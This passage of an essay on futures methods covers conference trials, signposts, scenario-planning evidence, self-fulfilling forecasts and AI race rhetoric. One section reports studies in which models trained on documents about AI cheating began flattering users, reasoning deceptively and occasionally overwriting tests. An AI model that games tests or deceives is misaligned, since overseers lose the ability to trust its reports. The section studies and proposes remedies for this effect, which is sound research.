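Of the rules, the video requirement bears most directly on understanding. Huiberts (2026), in *The STOC Video*, notes that STOC has asked authors for videos since 2020, originally because of the pandemic. Reviewers can now use them to decide. STOC's *Author Video Instructions* require a video of 20 to 30 minutes in which an author appears. Authors may use AI to help with the slides and the organisation of the talk, so somebody could rehearse an explanation without understanding much of it. Fortnow (2026), in *How Will We Judge?*, expects a similar problem with disclosures. He predicts that once committees use them to judge people, authors will word them carefully or even misleadingly.

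Reviewers don't have to watch the videos, yet they may reject a paper for a poor talk alone. If only suspicious reviewers watch, the committee will learn little about whether watching helps. It could instead choose half of the papers at random and ask their reviewers to watch. Someone would then call a sample of authors from both halves, ask each three new questions, and check which half's reviewers had judged the authors' understanding more accurately. Watching every video once would take about 690 hours, or seven hours per committee member, so it is worth knowing whether that time is well spent. Making the videos also takes authors time. Huiberts spends half a week on one. STOC asks for much less polish, but even at one day each, 1,665 videos would take about seven working years.

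None of this yet shows whether the rules lead to mathematics that other people understand. To find out, the group would take a random sample of accepted papers a year after the conference and ask specialists who didn't write them to explain the results. It would do the same for STOC 2026 and for another conference without a video rule, then use the comparison formula above. If the share of STOC results that specialists could explain didn't improve relative to the other conference, that would count against the idea that making authors explain their work helps others understand it. The test would be crude, because with 100 papers from each conference in each year, and about half of them explained, chance alone could easily produce an apparent effect of up to 20 points in either direction. This is a strong reason to draw lots within STOC as well.

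STOC's *Call for Papers* schedules decisions for 1 February 2027 and the start of the conference for 6 June, so in December 2026 there is still time to write down predictions. Hiring could provide a second trial. Fortnow quotes a statement by theory faculty that asks hiring committees to consider at most three of a candidate's works from July 2026 onwards and to test understanding more thoroughly, perhaps with a talk at the blackboard. If some departments adopt this and others don't, researchers can compare them, though departments that volunteer may already care more about understanding.

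### Signposts

A conference trial produces results within a year or two, but the future it is meant to serve is set in 2040. In the meantime, a group can use signposts, which are observable events or measures it names in advance, to help judge whether that future is still on course. Signposts differ from the "weak signals" of *Anticipatory Data Governance in the Age of AI* (2026), which are early and often ambiguous signs of change that people collect without assigning probabilities. Weak signals are good for noticing something new but less useful for changing one's mind, since anyone who looks for signs of a favourite future will find some.

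The 372 results that OpenAI released in October 2026 could provide a signpost for mathematics. A group could predict that by the end of 2027, for at least 100 of them, an independent specialist will have passed a test on an explanation of the result. The list is fixed, so new theorems can't distort the count.

How far a signpost should move an estimate depends on how much likelier it is if the future is on course than if it isn't. If p is the probability beforehand and r is this ratio, the new probability is:

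pr / (pr + 1 − p)

Suppose a group gives the future with tested explanations a 10 per cent chance. It thinks the signpost has a 60 per cent chance of appearing if that future is on course and 15 per cent if not, so r is 4. If the signpost appears, the probability rises to 0.4 / 1.3, or about 31 per cent. If the end of 2027 passes without it, r is 0.40 / 0.85, and the probability falls to about 5 per cent. (All these estimates are invented.)

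Even after good news, the future still has less than an even chance of happening. People tend to forget this when a signpost they have been waiting for appears. They also pick signposts that would appear anyway. For example, "AI proves more theorems next year" is almost certain with or without tested explanations, so r is close to 1 and the estimate should hardly move.

A second signpost with a ratio of 4 would raise the probability from 31 to 64 per cent, but only if it adds independent evidence. For example, AI systems might learn to write excellent explanations, specialists might then understand 100 of OpenAI's results, and a journal might start testing explanations because this has become easy. The journal's decision would partly repeat the evidence from the first signpost. The group should therefore ask how much likelier the decision is *given* that the first signpost has appeared. If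 the answer is 1.5 times, the probability rises only to 40 per cent.

Signposts need exact definitions. In February 2026 the mathematical physicist Peter Woit suspected that AI-written papers were flooding his field. In *Looks Like it is Happening…* (Woit, 2026), he counted 1,137 high-energy theory papers in a public archive for January, up from 659 a year earlier. A reader pointed out that the search might be sorting papers by the date of their latest revision. By original submission date, the rise was from 544 to 617, or 13 per cent instead of 73. Woit corrected the post and still saw a significant increase. A group that had defined its signpost only as "submissions nearly double" could have redrawn its whole cone because of a search setting.

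### When to drop a condition, redraw the cone or stop

After each cycle, the group first has to decide whether the idea failed or the trial was run badly. If reviewers never opened the videos, STOC won't have learned whether watching them helps, and it should run the trial properly. If reviewers watched attentively and still couldn't tell which authors understood their work, the committee should try something else, such as live questions.

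A group should drop a condition from its list of targets if somebody secures it and the outcome doesn't change. Suppose a department gives its staff six weeks a year to test explanations, and they fail the tests as often as people who squeezed the work into their evenings. This suggests that lack of time wasn't the obstacle, at least with explanations of that quality. The condition may matter again once the explanations improve, so the group should record why it dropped it. A group can also drop a condition that another team has met, or that a second route, such as testing by students, makes unnecessary.

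The group should redraw the cone when a future changes class. If it calls a future probable above 50 per cent, one that rises from 10 to 31 per cent is still only plausible, but one that rises to 64 per cent becomes probable. A new baseline is an even better reason to redraw the cone. For example, METR's shorter doubling time turned some extreme scenarios into ordinary extrapolations. Preferences can change as well, particularly when people have lived with a rule for a year and discovered its drawbacks. The group should keep the old cone so that it can see later which judgments it got wrong.

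The group should stop when no likely result of another cycle would change what anybody does. This may be because the work has succeeded, for instance if most journals have adopted tested explanations and nobody wants to go back. It may also be because the group can no longer influence the decision, as would happen if AI companies stopped publishing their proofs. The group should stop early if the trial harms the people in it. If doctoral students are spending a day a week writing explanations for which their supervisors get the credit, somebody should change the rule without waiting for a statistically significant result.

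## Whether the method improves judgment, and how published futures change events

A group can run a good trial and revise its cone without learning whether drawing the cone helped, because it might have chosen the same target after an hour's conversation. No published study has tested the whole method against an alternative, so the evidence has to come from studies of its parts. Researchers have tested scenario work the most, but they have run few experiments on it.

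### What scenarios do to people's judgment

Early experiments gave conflicting results on whether scenarios make people more or less confident. In two experiments reported in Schoemaker's *Multiple Scenario Development* (1993), business students forecast quantities such as profit margins and gave wider ranges around their estimates after using scenarios. Wider ranges are usually an improvement, because most people's ranges are too narrow, but these experiments had no control group. In a 1996 experiment by Kuhn and Sniezek that did have one, scenarios made psychology students more confident in their forecasts of things like Chicago's murder rate decades ahead.

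Schoemaker suspected that scenarios counter one bias with another, because the conjunction fallacy might lead overconfident people to take more outcomes seriously. Derbyshire, Dhami and colleagues (2023) report in *The value of experiments in futures and foresight science* that neither their own experiment nor an earlier set of field experiments reproduced the effect. In a later reply to Schoemaker, Derbyshire et al. (2023) agreed that the 1993 paper had never tested this explanation directly.

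Those field experiments are the most realistic evidence available. In *Effect of Scenario Planning on Field Experts' Judgment of Long-Range Investment Decisions* (2014), Phadnis, Caplice and colleagues worked with experts who were advising American transport agencies on roads, railways and ports for the next 30 years. Each expert spent a morning on one randomly assigned scenario and heard about the others after lunch. Between the first and last questionnaires, 55 per cent of 343 judgments changed at a state transport department, and 70 per cent of 285 changed at an ocean port. Average confidence at the port barely changed, from 81.1 to 81.4 per cent.

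The experts' judgments moved towards the scenario they had been given. Among the port experts' changed judgments, 47 per cent became more favourable to the investment, compared with 63 per cent when the expert's group had found the investment useful in its scenario. This comparison is partly circular, because the experts whose judgments changed had also voted on which investments were useful. Experts who began completely certain changed only 37 per cent of their judgments after one scenario, compared with 71 per cent overall.

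At a federal agency, 27 experts chose a strategy for each of 13 kinds of infrastructure, before and after seeing several scenarios.

| Strategy | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Option 1, least flexible: build specific projects | 65% | 50% |
| Option 2 | 15% | 15% |
| Option 3 | 12% | 23% |
| Option 4, most flexible: set money aside for that kind of infrastructure | 7% | 11% |

The shift towards flexibility is fairly large, and it is what scenario planners hope for. The statistical evidence for it is weaker than it looks, because Phadnis and colleagues treated the 351 recommendations as independent, although each expert made 13 of them. There was again no control group, since the agencies needed everyone's advice, so some of the shift could come from people who change their answers whenever they fill in a questionnaire twice. A flexible plan also isn't always better, because bridges go unrepaired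 while the money for them is set aside.

Laboratory experiments can include a proper comparison. Meissner and Wulf (2013), in *Cognitive benefits of scenario planning*, tested 252 graduate management students and found that scenario planning reduced framing bias, the tendency to choose differently when the same options are worded differently. It also improved decision quality more than traditional planning tools did, although the students rated their own decisions. Healey and Hodgkinson (2024), in *Overcoming strategic persistence*, used a business game in which players had to abandon their old strategy to succeed. Those who had imagined several futures for their industry were more likely to believe in a new strategy, and so to switch to the winning one. The exercise helped less if the old strategy had served a player very well, yet successful organisations may need the help most. The game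 also guaranteed that switching was the right choice, and real organisations have no such guarantee.

The largest randomised test found that evaluating scenarios before forecasting had no measurable effect on accuracy, bias or overconfidence. In *Rationalizing Firm Forecasts*, Bloom, Codreanu and Fletcher (2025) paid more than 6,000 American firms to predict their own sales for the next three months, and in two of the ten rounds they asked randomly chosen firms to evaluate scenarios first. Only 18 per cent of all forecasts came within 10 per cent of the true figure. Showing firms their own past sales raised that share by about 2 percentage points. Scenario training slightly helped the forecasters whom Mellers and colleagues studied, but that training included a warning about probabilities.

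A group should therefore use scenarios to get people to reconsider a plan, and use other methods to improve forecasts. Forecasting three months of sales is a poor test of a method meant for decades, so the null result doesn't show whether scenarios help with long-range choices. But the result makes it hard to believe that imagining several futures improves every kind of judgment about them.

### Do people hear "plausible" and "probable" differently?

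Using the cone assumes that people can tell its classes apart. Derbyshire, Dhami and colleagues (2025) ran a controlled test of this assumption in *Adapting Scenario Planning to Create an Expectation for Surprises*. Participants looked at diagrams of forces affecting either the coronavirus pandemic or the housing market in Britain, and gave the most extreme high and low outcomes they could think of. These outcomes had to be "probable" for one group, "plausible" for another and "surprising" for a third.

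The first two groups gave similar answers, and a follow-up analysis showed that participants understood the two words similarly. Only the third group gave more extreme values. This is a problem for any workshop that relies on the word "plausible" to broaden people's thinking, as the usual two-axis method does.

This is a smaller problem for the cone if the group uses Voros's tests instead of just the labels. "Could this happen, given what we know about how journals work?" and "Is there evidence that it is happening?" are hard to confuse. When a group is still producing futures, it should ask for surprising ones. People asked for a plausible number of AI proofs in 2040 will probably extend the present trend a little, while people asked for a number that would astonish them may have to think about what could cause it. But a more extreme answer isn't necessarily more accurate, and the experiment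 measured only how extreme the answers were.

### Why better evidence is hard to get

Derbyshire and colleagues count at least 23 ways of making scenarios, few of which, they note, researchers have tested. Scenario planners have mostly published case studies instead. *Towards a (Pragmatic) Science of Strategic Intervention* argues that these are mainly success stories, which can't show where a technique stops working, and examines a failure. *Scenario planning interventions in organizations* compares a failed project with a successful one and suggests that interviews beforehand can show whether an organisation is ready. Some organisations cope with a painful choice by defending a failing strategy, putting off the decision or leaving it to others. If consultants learn to avoid these clients, their success rate will rise even if the method doesn't improve.

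Comparing organisations that use scenarios with those that don't has a similar flaw. Phadnis and colleagues mention a field study in which firms that used scenario planning grew faster and were more profitable, but strong firms may have more time and money for planning.

A randomised trial would solve this, but it needs a lot of workshops. Because people in the same workshop influence one another, each workshop counts as one case. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference d between two success rates, with the usual 5 per cent threshold for significance, each arm of the trial needs roughly:

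n ≈ 16 × p(1 − p) / d²

Here p is the average of the two success rates. Suppose half of ordinary discussions lead to a good research target, and the method raises this to 60 per cent. Then p is 0.55, d is 0.10 and n is about 400, which means about 800 workshops across the two groups. A research centre that ran ten workshops a year would need 80 years to hold them all.

A trial of the method would also need someone to decide which targets were good. If the future is set in 2040, waiting for the outcome isn't practical, and many other things will have influenced it by then. Specialists could instead rate each group's choice without knowing how the group made it. Ratings from 1 to 10 would require fewer workshops to detect a difference than yes-or-no verdicts. The comparison groups should spend just as long on an ordinary discussion, or the trial might only show that a day of thinking helps.

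The specialists should be outsiders, because the people who evaluate a futures exercise have often run it themselves. Phadnis and colleagues also evaluated their own exercise, although they found that scenarios left confidence unchanged, which is not the result an advocate would have wanted.

fp21's *How to Predict the Future in Foreign Policy* describes a review that found little evidence for foresight methods and little interest in evaluating them. It treats this as a reason for caution and more research, not for giving up on the methods. It also points out that policymakers often ignore predictions, so more accurate ones may not lead to better action.

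### What happened after backcasting projects

The best follow-up study of backcasting is still Quist's 2007 book, which examined three Dutch projects five to ten years after they ended. One explored replacing meat with new protein foods, another looked at combining several uses of the same land, and the third was the part of SusHouse that dealt with what households eat. The first two led to substantial further work, including new research programmes. The household project led to much less, even though its participants also produced visions and proposals.

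Quist concluded that backcasting can lead to action but doesn't do so automatically. It helped if an influential person championed the vision and if institutions protected the early work. Even the successes were still niches after a decade and had not transformed farming or diets. With only three cases and no comparison cases, nobody can say how much of the later research would have happened anyway. Meat substitutes, for example, had other supporters.

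This matters for the invented plan to have every theorem explained by 2040, which still lacks a reason for other universities to copy the first department's trial. The group should find a champion outside the department before the trial begins, perhaps at a national funder, and ask what result would persuade that person to pay for trials in five more departments.

### Who takes part, and which futures they see

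Computing researchers have taken up scenarios quickly. Barnett and colleagues found an average of two papers a year from 2015 to 2020 and 15 in 2024. Of the 59 papers they reviewed, 22 mainly aimed to learn what people need and value, 12 to let marginalised groups imagine technology for themselves, 10 to provoke ethical reflection, 10 to anticipate threats, and 5 to explore reactions to novel devices.

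They also graded how much power participants had. The last column adds invented examples from mathematics.

| Level | What participants can do | Papers | Example with mathematics students |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Nothing, because the researchers write and judge the scenarios | 3 | No students take part |
| Consult | Rank options or comment on them | 21 | Students rate two futures |
| Include | Change what the researchers have written | 13 | Students rewrite the parts they find false |
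| Collaborate | Help create the scenarios, with less authority than the researchers | 17 | Students write futures, and researchers choose which to study |
| Own | Design the process and decide what comes of it | 5 | Students choose the question and what to do with the answer |

People without professional expertise wrote or judged the scenarios in 64 per cent of the papers, but they had real control in only five papers. Studies that aimed to find out what people need, the most common purpose, tended to use the weakest kind of participation. Such participation may be enough for designing a voice assistant, but not for action research. The review classifies purposes and procedures, so it can't show whether the participants' futures affected any product or law.

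A second review, *Let's Talk Futures* (Sanchez, Wang and colleagues, 2025), examined how researchers in human–computer interaction, the study of how people use technology, discuss the future. It screened 2,621 of the field's most influential papers from 2008 to 2023. Only 205 discussed a future in any depth, while 259 mentioned one in passing, typically in a sentence or two about how useful the new device would be.

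Even among the 205 papers, few considered long-term effects in detail, and those that mentioned "the long term" seldom gave a number of years. Many extended a current technology in a straight line, including some that used speculative design to avoid doing so. The field was much better at describing how a technology would feel to use, which futures studies tends to neglect. Sanchez and colleagues describe a study in which young Black adults designed utopian technologies but still found it hard to imagine them in a world without racism.

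A group that studies AI can easily fall into the same pattern, because the best data are about what AI can do. In the mathematical example, time horizons and numbers of proofs are easy to extrapolate. Trends in student debt or how long departments keep junior staff are less exciting, but they may determine who has time to understand a proof. At least one what-if future should therefore start from a trend outside technology.

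### Forecasts that make themselves true or false

A published future can influence people besides those who imagined it. The sociologist Robert Merton described the self-fulfilling prophecy in 1948, using the example of a sound bank. A rumour spreads that the bank is about to fail, depositors rush to withdraw their money, and the bank fails. A prophecy can also be self-defeating, as when a forecast of a traffic jam persuades so many drivers to stay at home that the jam never forms.

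To describe both, let p be the probability that a forecaster publishes and f(p) the actual probability once people have reacted. The forecast is accurate if:

f(p) = p

Suppose the chance that the backlog of unexplained theorems doubles by 2029 is 80 per cent if nobody worries about it, and falls as the published forecast p rises, so that the true chance is f(p) = 0.8 − 0.6p. Publishing a forecast of 80 per cent alarms people enough to lower the true chance to 32 per cent. That forecast is far too high, though it may do more good than an accurate one. The only accurate forecast is 50 per cent, because publishing it makes the true chance 50 per cent. In 1954, the economists Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani and, separately, Herbert Simon showed that an accurate public forecast exists even when people react to it, as long as their reaction has no sudden jumps.

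Self-fulfilling forecasts raise a harder problem because more than one may be accurate. Suppose journals will accept unexplained proofs if they expect their rivals to. If the published chance of widespread acceptance is above 50 per cent, the true chance is 90 per cent. Otherwise it is 10 per cent. Forecasts of 90 and 10 per cent would both be accurate, so scoring the forecaster afterwards can't show which one should have been published. Whoever publishes the forecast is helping to choose the future, so the choice depends on what people prefer as well as what they expect.

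A what-if future has no probability attached, but publishing it can still help bring about or prevent the events it describes. It can make an outcome seem more likely, change what readers expect other people to do, or make something strange seem normal. For example, one invented future has people using AI proofs without opening them. An editor might read it as a warning and start requiring explanations, while a start-up founder might read it as a business plan. The effect on events depends more on which readers can act than on how many react each way.

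### Does talk of a race start one?

The most important dispute about how published futures change events concerns competition between countries. In *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (2018), Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh argue that describing AI development as a race is dangerous even if no race is under way. The description encourages each side to see the other as a threat and makes cooperation harder. It can also start a real race, in which developers have reason to neglect safety. They recommend talking about AI as a shared project with benefits for everyone.

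Whether the argument works depends on what each side would do if it trusted the other. Suppose two countries each gain 10 units if both hold back. A country that races gains 6 units whatever the other does, and one that holds back while its rival races gains nothing. If a country thinks its rival will race with probability r, holding back has an expected value of 10(1 − r), so racing is better when r is above 0.4. A popular story that raises r from 0.3 to 0.5 would therefore lead the country to race. The rival would see this and race too, making the story come true.

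Now suppose that racing against a country that holds back gains 12 units instead of 6. Racing is then better whatever the other side does, and no story changes that. Game theorists call the first situation a stag hunt and the second a prisoner's dilemma. People who worry about race rhetoric usually have something like a stag hunt in mind, while those who dismiss the worry tend to assume a prisoner's dilemma. In a prisoner's dilemma, softer language won't help much, and the countries need an enforceable agreement.

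Two historical cases in which people sincerely believed they were in a race, but were wrong about their rival, give some support to Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh. Haydn Belfield's *Are you really in a race?* (2022) describes how the physicist Leo Szilárd urged the United States to build an atomic bomb before Germany could, although Germany never came close. Around 1960, American planners feared that the Soviet Union had far more long-range missiles than the United States, but it had only four. In *The Most Dangerous Fiction* (2025), Ó hÉigeartaigh argued that there was little evidence that China was racing the United States to superintelligence.

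But it would also be dangerous to overlook a real race. *AI 2027* depicts one as a warning, and a reader who takes it that way may be more willing to support a treaty. Anyone who includes a race in a scenario should treat it as a claim that needs evidence, and explain what the rival is doing now, how anyone knows this, and what would persuade the rival to stop.

### When AI systems read the stories

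Language models also learn from published futures. Their training text includes novels, news and research papers about AI that deceives people or seizes power. If a model learns from these texts that AI behaves this way, it might behave that way itself.

Researchers at Anthropic tested part of this idea in *Training on Documents About Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking* (2025). Reward hacking means getting a high score by cheating, for example by rewriting the test a program is supposed to pass. They trained some models on invented documents that described Anthropic's Claude as a frequent cheat but did not show how to cheat. These models became more likely to flatter users and reason deceptively, and they occasionally tried to overwrite tests. Further training, similar to what commercial models receive, removed the worst behaviour, though slight effects remained.

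*Alignment Pretraining* (2026), by Cameron Tice and colleagues, trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on different mixtures of text. Adding many synthetic documents about misaligned AI made the models behave worse in tests. Adding documents about AI that behaves well cut the rate of misaligned answers from 45 to 9 per cent. Later training weakened these differences but did not eliminate them.

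So the effect is real in controlled conditions, but it is unclear how much it matters for one published scenario. The experiments used large numbers of documents on a single theme, while a 50-page scenario is a tiny part of a commercial model's training data. The models were also small by 2026 standards. Larger ones might be better at distinguishing a story from a description of themselves, or the story might influence them more.

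Asking people not to write about dangerous AI would sacrifice a lot, and there are other remedies. Developers can leave such texts out of the early stages of training, or add good examples, which worked well in the experiment. Authors can help by putting a standard marker in the file so that developers can find and exclude it. Authors who expect models to be trained on their work might include AI systems that notice a problem and report it, where that is believable.

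### Publishing a future responsibly

If a group responds to all these dangers by keeping its what-if futures private, other people will still publish theirs. AI companies describe the futures their products are supposed to bring, and trend lines appear every month. If everyone else is silent, the baseline becomes the only future most people see, and they may start to treat it as inevitable. An editor who has read only that AI will soon write every proof has little reason to consider what journals could do about it. Publishing also lets outsiders find mistakes, including a condition the group forgot.

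This is a good argument for publishing, but with safeguards. The first is to say what kind of future the text describes, both at the beginning and wherever somebody is likely to copy a passage. "This is a what-if future, and we think it has less than a 5 per cent chance" is much clearer than "this is a scenario". People may share a chart on social media without the text around it, so the label belongs inside the chart as well.

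The port experts who spent a morning with a single scenario moved towards whichever one they were given, and a reader with only one story will probably do the same. This is a reason to publish contrasting futures together. The futures should differ in what people do, because two versions of the same disaster leave the reader with the same expectation. For mathematics, the future where nobody understands the proofs could appear beside the one where every proof has a tested explanation, at about the same length and with equally vivid details. The second should include one of its drawbacks, the hospital's two-year wait for a theorem, so that it doesn't read like an advertisement.

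Stating the conditions that a future depends on gives readers something to act on. If the bad future depends on journals accepting unexplained proofs, the group should say so and name who could change the rule. This also weakens any self-fulfilling effect, because readers can see that the outcome depends on choices not yet made. When the future involves deliberate harm, however, a list of everything an attacker would need could help the attacker more than the public. In that case, the group should share the details only with the people who can fix the weakness.

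Finally, the group should test how its published futures affect readers. It could randomly assign 1,200 mathematicians, 400 to each condition, to read only the bad future, both futures or neither. Each person would then say how likely the bad future is, what they expect their colleagues to do, and whether they would submit a proof they couldn't explain. If 40 per cent of those who read only the bad future would submit one, compared with 30 per cent of those who read neither, the story is encouraging what it was meant to prevent. If the figure is also 30 per cent among those who read both, the group should publish the two futures together and ask journalists not to print one without the other.
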